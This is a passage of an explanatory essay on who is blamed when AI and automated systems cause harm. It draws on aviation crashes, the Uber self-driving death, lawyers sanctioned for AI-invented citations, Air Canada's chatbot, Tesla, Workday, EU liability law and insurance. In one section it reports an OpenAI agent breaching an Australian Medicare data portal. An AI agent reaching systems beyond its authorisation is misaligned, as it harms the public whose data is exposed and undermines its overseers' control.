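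This would place the blame on whoever has the authority to stop the system, which few existing rules do. It could also make that authority unwelcome. A patient would rather sue a large hospital system than a start-up, so a hospital's lawyers might advise it to leave that authority with the supplier. Nonalgorithmic notes that the text doesn't exclude a hospital that configures such an AI system. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the state's pilots. The draft has no bill number yet, and the AI office is still asking for comments before the 2027 session.

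## Who is blamed when a deployed AI system causes harm?

Utah's draft law would attach blame to whoever can switch an AI system off. But after accidents with automated machines, blame has often gone to the person closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who also co-wrote the Sepsis Watch study, calls that person a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from cars, whose front ends fold up in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with limited control over a technology absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

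### Air France Flight 447

The idea grew out of a study of autopilot lawsuits that Elish wrote with Tim Hwang. Courts kept holding pilots responsible as machines took over more of the flying. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), for example, a federal court in Ohio held that pilots flying on autopilot still had to keep a constant lookout. American regulations still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft.

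Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane switched to a mode that lacked its usual protection against stalling. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The Airbus controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, so at one point one pushed while the other pulled. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected its readings, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

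French investigators listed several causes of the Air France 447 crash, including the pilots' training and the feedback they got from the system. American news reports led with the pilots. CNN's story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew the tubes that measure airspeed could ice up and had started to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish thinks certification encourages blaming the pilot. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. But people who mostly watch a machine lose attention and skill, so they handle sudden emergencies badly. The certificate covers only the autopilot, so if it gives the required time and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

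Her second case, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, is similar. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they misread the state of the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct gauge for an important water level.

Elish writes about public perceptions, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Air France and Airbus later stood trial for manslaughter in Paris, so French prosecutors looked beyond the pilots. In Elish's counterexample, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the story broke almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly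 after sudden, well-publicised accidents. The operator's position also matters, since the pilots and the plant operators could at least tell that something was wrong.

### The Uber safety driver

The Uber crash of March 2018 met both conditions. A self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and brake in an emergency. A preliminary report by federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and Elish cites an estimate that this braking would have stopped the car in time.

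Police released video of Vasquez looking down, and within days the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

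Elish's article, published before any charges were filed, correctly predicted who would face them. But Vasquez was able to brake, and her job was to watch the road. The final federal report named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of drivers. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. It seems fair that she answered for looking away, but much less fair that she alone faced a criminal court, since Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly.

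### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have punished lawyers for AI errors more often than any other occupation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 after two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a database of decisions about material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

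Charlotin's 2,334 decisions are those in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content. Many ended with a warning, and Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most involve people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill AI (2026), a seller of legal data that analysed the American entries in October.

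| American entries, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All decisions | 1,492 |
| Involving people representing themselves | 885 |
| Involving lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyer entries marked as a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer entries with a payment of more than $1 | 158 |

The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, although these sums mix fines with the other side's legal costs. Courts also consider how lawyers respond once somebody notices the error. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, but wrote that an early admission might have reduced the penalty.

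The companies that make the tools are not involved in these cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the risk, citing a 2025 article that measured error rates of 17% to 33% in research tools sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer had used a product from Westlaw, one of the largest legal publishers, and the court held that using it did not change the duty to check.

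This is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because the lawyer has plenty of control. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists. A lawyer usually has days to do this, while the pilots of Flight 447 had about four minutes to understand a failing aircraft at night.

Blame inside a law firm is harder to predict. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents a combined $59,500, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, who had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility, was not fined, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

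Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that didn't exist. The firm already had rules on using AI and had given more than 200 staff AI training. The judge made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm. That outcome is reasonable in this case, since the lawyer's role meant he knew the rules. But it also gives employers a reason to value training records as a defence after an accident, whether or not the training prevents accidents.

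The number of cases fell through 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools. If he is right, developers have done more to reduce the problem than judges have by fining lawyers. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions are added to the database late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The third-quarter figure will probably keep rising.

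### The airline and the carmaker

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, which the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

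Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal replied that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. The decision is final, but it doesn't bind other courts.

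No employee had spoken to Moffatt, so the airline had no employee to blame. The company that supplied the chatbot was not a party to the case. Moffatt had bought his ticket from Air Canada, so he could sue it without knowing who had built the software.

The Tesla case is more mixed. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone, and while he was bending down to look for it, the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that he had admitted fault.

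In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled separately. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. Juries in two California cases in 2023 had sided with Tesla, so the Miami verdict does not yet establish a pattern.

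The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, McGee, but Tesla owed most of the damages because the award included punitive damages. These punished Tesla for its decisions about where Autopilot could run and how to describe it, in which McGee had no part.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether blame can extend beyond the organisation that uses a system to the company that supplies it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. Every employer rejected him, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

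American employment discrimination law mainly covers employers and their agents, so Mobley had to show that a software company like Workday could be an agent. In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin ruled that it could. She reasoned that spreadsheets and email are not agents because nobody delegates responsibility to them. But Mobley alleged that Workday's tools rejected some candidates and recommended others, which is a traditional part of hiring. She gave the example, described in a Mondaq article, of a vendor that secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. If vendors could not be liable, possibly nobody would be, because the employers would not have intended to discriminate. In a passage quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the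 modern era".

In May 2025 the judge in the Workday AI bias suit let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). They had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs (2026). Workday argued in January that federal age discrimination law does not protect applicants from rules that are neutral on paper but harm older people more. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, so the question could decide much of the case on appeal.

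Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software rejects people for signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it improperly. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that under California law an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, even if the employer would not be.

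No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. Whether the tools make hiring decisions would matter at trial, because the agency argument depends on the software having done part of the recruiter's job. A vendor has a stronger defence if it can show that a person reviewed every application, so vendors have a reason to want a recruiter in the process even if the recruiter only clicks "confirm".

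### A breach by the developer's own agent

Tesla could blame a driver, and Workday could blame the employers that used its software, but OpenAI had no such party to blame when one of its own agents breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

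OpenAI had trained the model and was running the agent, so it was both developer and deployer. No hospital had signed a contract that shifted the risk, and no clinician had approved the agent's actions. By November, the consequences were mainly political, with the government planning tighter rules. Blame is easy to assign, but the case is difficult to pursue because the public body that suffered the breach had no enforceable agreement with OpenAI.

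### Why a licence makes someone easier to punish

A court can sanction a lawyer under existing law within weeks of a bad filing. The lawyer signs the document, and federal rules treat the signature as a promise that he has checked the contents. He appears before the court, so it already has power over him. He also belongs to a licensing body that keeps a register, publishes standards and can suspend him. In June 2026 a Canadian lawyer who had used invented citations had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers. An expert told Law Times that no Canadian court or tribunal had set a higher figure (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

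A software engineer whose prompt change removes allergy warnings cannot be struck off a professional register, because there isn't one, and the patient will probably never learn the engineer's name. Malpractice law offers little help either, because American courts have almost always refused to hold software staff to the kind of professional standard they apply to doctors (Tobey, 2018, *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*). Most of these courts reasoned that software work lacks uniform training, standards set by the occupation itself, and state licensing.

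The main exception is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), in which a federal appeals court held computer consultants from an accounting firm to a professional standard because of their superior knowledge. A later court refused to extend the ruling, saying it depended on the consultants working for accountants, whom clients could already sue for malpractice. Tobey thinks that court misread the decision, which relied on the consultants' knowledge of computers.

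An occupation doesn't need licensing to be held to a higher standard. An influential summary of American negligence law also applies one to skilled trades, including electricians, plumbers and blacksmiths. Tobey, a lawyer who was advising technology companies, expected courts to change their minds as software took over the work of doctors and lawyers. He cited the licensing exam for software engineers as one sign of change, but it ended for lack of candidates the year after he wrote. His account of the overall pattern also dates from 2018, and newer rulings may have shifted it.

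Recent American legal claims have mostly treated the software as a defective product, which avoids the question of which individuals are to blame. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026. This approach can make a company pay, but it doesn't create a legal duty for any engineer.

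Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, the presence of a skilled professional between a manufacturer and an injured person can also weaken or defeat the injured person's claim against the manufacturer. The doctrine developed for products such as prescription drugs, where the doctor knows the patient and the manufacturer doesn't. Applied to AI, it could add to the pressure that makes clinicians "liability sinks".

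### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers easier to sue. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by then. It was unclear whether the 1985 directive it replaces covered software that came without a physical object. The new one expressly covers software and AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

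Suppose a software firm first puts the discharge tool on sale in 2027, and a German hospital buys it that year. The woman with the penicillin allergy would have to prove that the tool was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the firm had been careless. A court could order the firm to disclose evidence. If the firm refused, the court would presume that the tool was defective. The court could also presume a defect if the technology made proof excessively difficult and she had shown that a defect was likely.

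The developer could be liable alongside the software firm if the developer's model was the defective component. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from a software update within its control. The firm would owe her the same amount even though the ward doctor missed the error, and it could not limit its liability to her by contract.

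Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as its manufacturer. If an integrator made the discharge tool recommend drug doses without the software firm's agreement, the integrator would probably be liable for a fatal dose, but it could still escape liability for a defect in a part it hadn't changed. Integrators have another reason to be careful about large changes, which may also make them providers under Article 25 of the AI Act.

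The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would have helped neither Mobley nor Moffatt. It also leaves the doctor's liability to national law. In 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposal for a companion law that would have made it easier to sue anyone who supplied or used AI carelessly. Europe has therefore made it easier for people with physical injuries to sue the manufacturer, but not to sue a careless deployer.

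### What insurers will cover

Most business insurance policies didn't mention AI until recently, so a company could argue that its ordinary cover included AI mistakes. Insurers have begun to add explicit exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

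Insurers can usually absorb one very large claim. They worry more about thousands of claims at once, as Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025. Fires and car crashes mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict how many it will pay for in a year. But a developer's update could remove allergy warnings at four hundred hospitals on the same morning.

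Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay out when a tool performs much worse than it did at the start. To price such a policy, somebody has to measure how well the tool works and keep measuring it. A hospital that bought this cover would have to arrange regular sampling of drafts, which nobody was assigned to do in the discharge example. Insurance could therefore fund a safety role in this case, although it discouraged firms from taking one on at Grenfell.

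Malpractice insurance generally covers a doctor's treatment decisions regardless of what software the doctor consulted. A hospital whose own policy excludes AI therefore has a financial reason to have a doctor sign every AI-written draft, because the doctor's insurer may then have to pay. Lawyers' policies, by contrast, commonly exclude court fines, so a lawyer may have to pay a $3,000 sanction personally.

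### How far the cases support Elish

The cases fit Elish's idea better for punishment than for compensation.

| Case | Person closest to the harm | Who could change the system | Who has answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Safety driver | Uber | Driver in criminal court, Uber by settlement |
| Invented citations | Lawyer | AI company | Lawyer, sometimes the firm |
| Air Canada | Nobody | Air Canada and its supplier | Air Canada |
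| Tesla, Key Largo | Driver | Tesla | Both, with Tesla owing most of the verdict |
| Workday | Recruiter, if one saw the application | Workday and the employers | Workday, still undecided |
| Medicare portal | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, mainly politically |

Individuals faced the criminal charges and professional sanctions, while organisations paid most of the large sums. An injured person's lawyer wants a defendant with money, which a safety driver doesn't have. Prosecutors and licensing bodies look for a person who broke a rule, and it is much easier to show that someone looked at a phone than that a company designed a job badly. Elish was writing about moral blame, so these payments don't refute her, but companies rarely avoid paying because the nearest human is blamed.

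Air Canada and OpenAI had no human operator to blame, so the blame moved to the organisation. This gives a cautious employer an incentive to keep a person in the process to protect itself from blame, and it could do so without giving her the time or power to catch errors.

Time also seems to have mattered, as Elish suggested with the Therac-25. The police chief in Tempe cleared Uber within days. The jury that found against Tesla reached its verdict six years after the crash, when the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the company's internal data. If accountability for AI depends on slow and expensive lawsuits, the manufacturer's part will tend to emerge only where the harm is serious enough to justify the cost of suing.

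These cases are a small and uneven sample. They are famous partly because something about them was unusual, and most AI errors never reach a court or a newspaper. A hospital can discipline or dismiss a doctor without any public record, and nobody counts how often that happens. The ward doctor in the discharge example had some control because she read the draft, but she couldn't see information that had never reached the model. A complaint to her licensing body would need only the letter she signed, while a claim against the developer would need the version history of a model the developer has since replaced.
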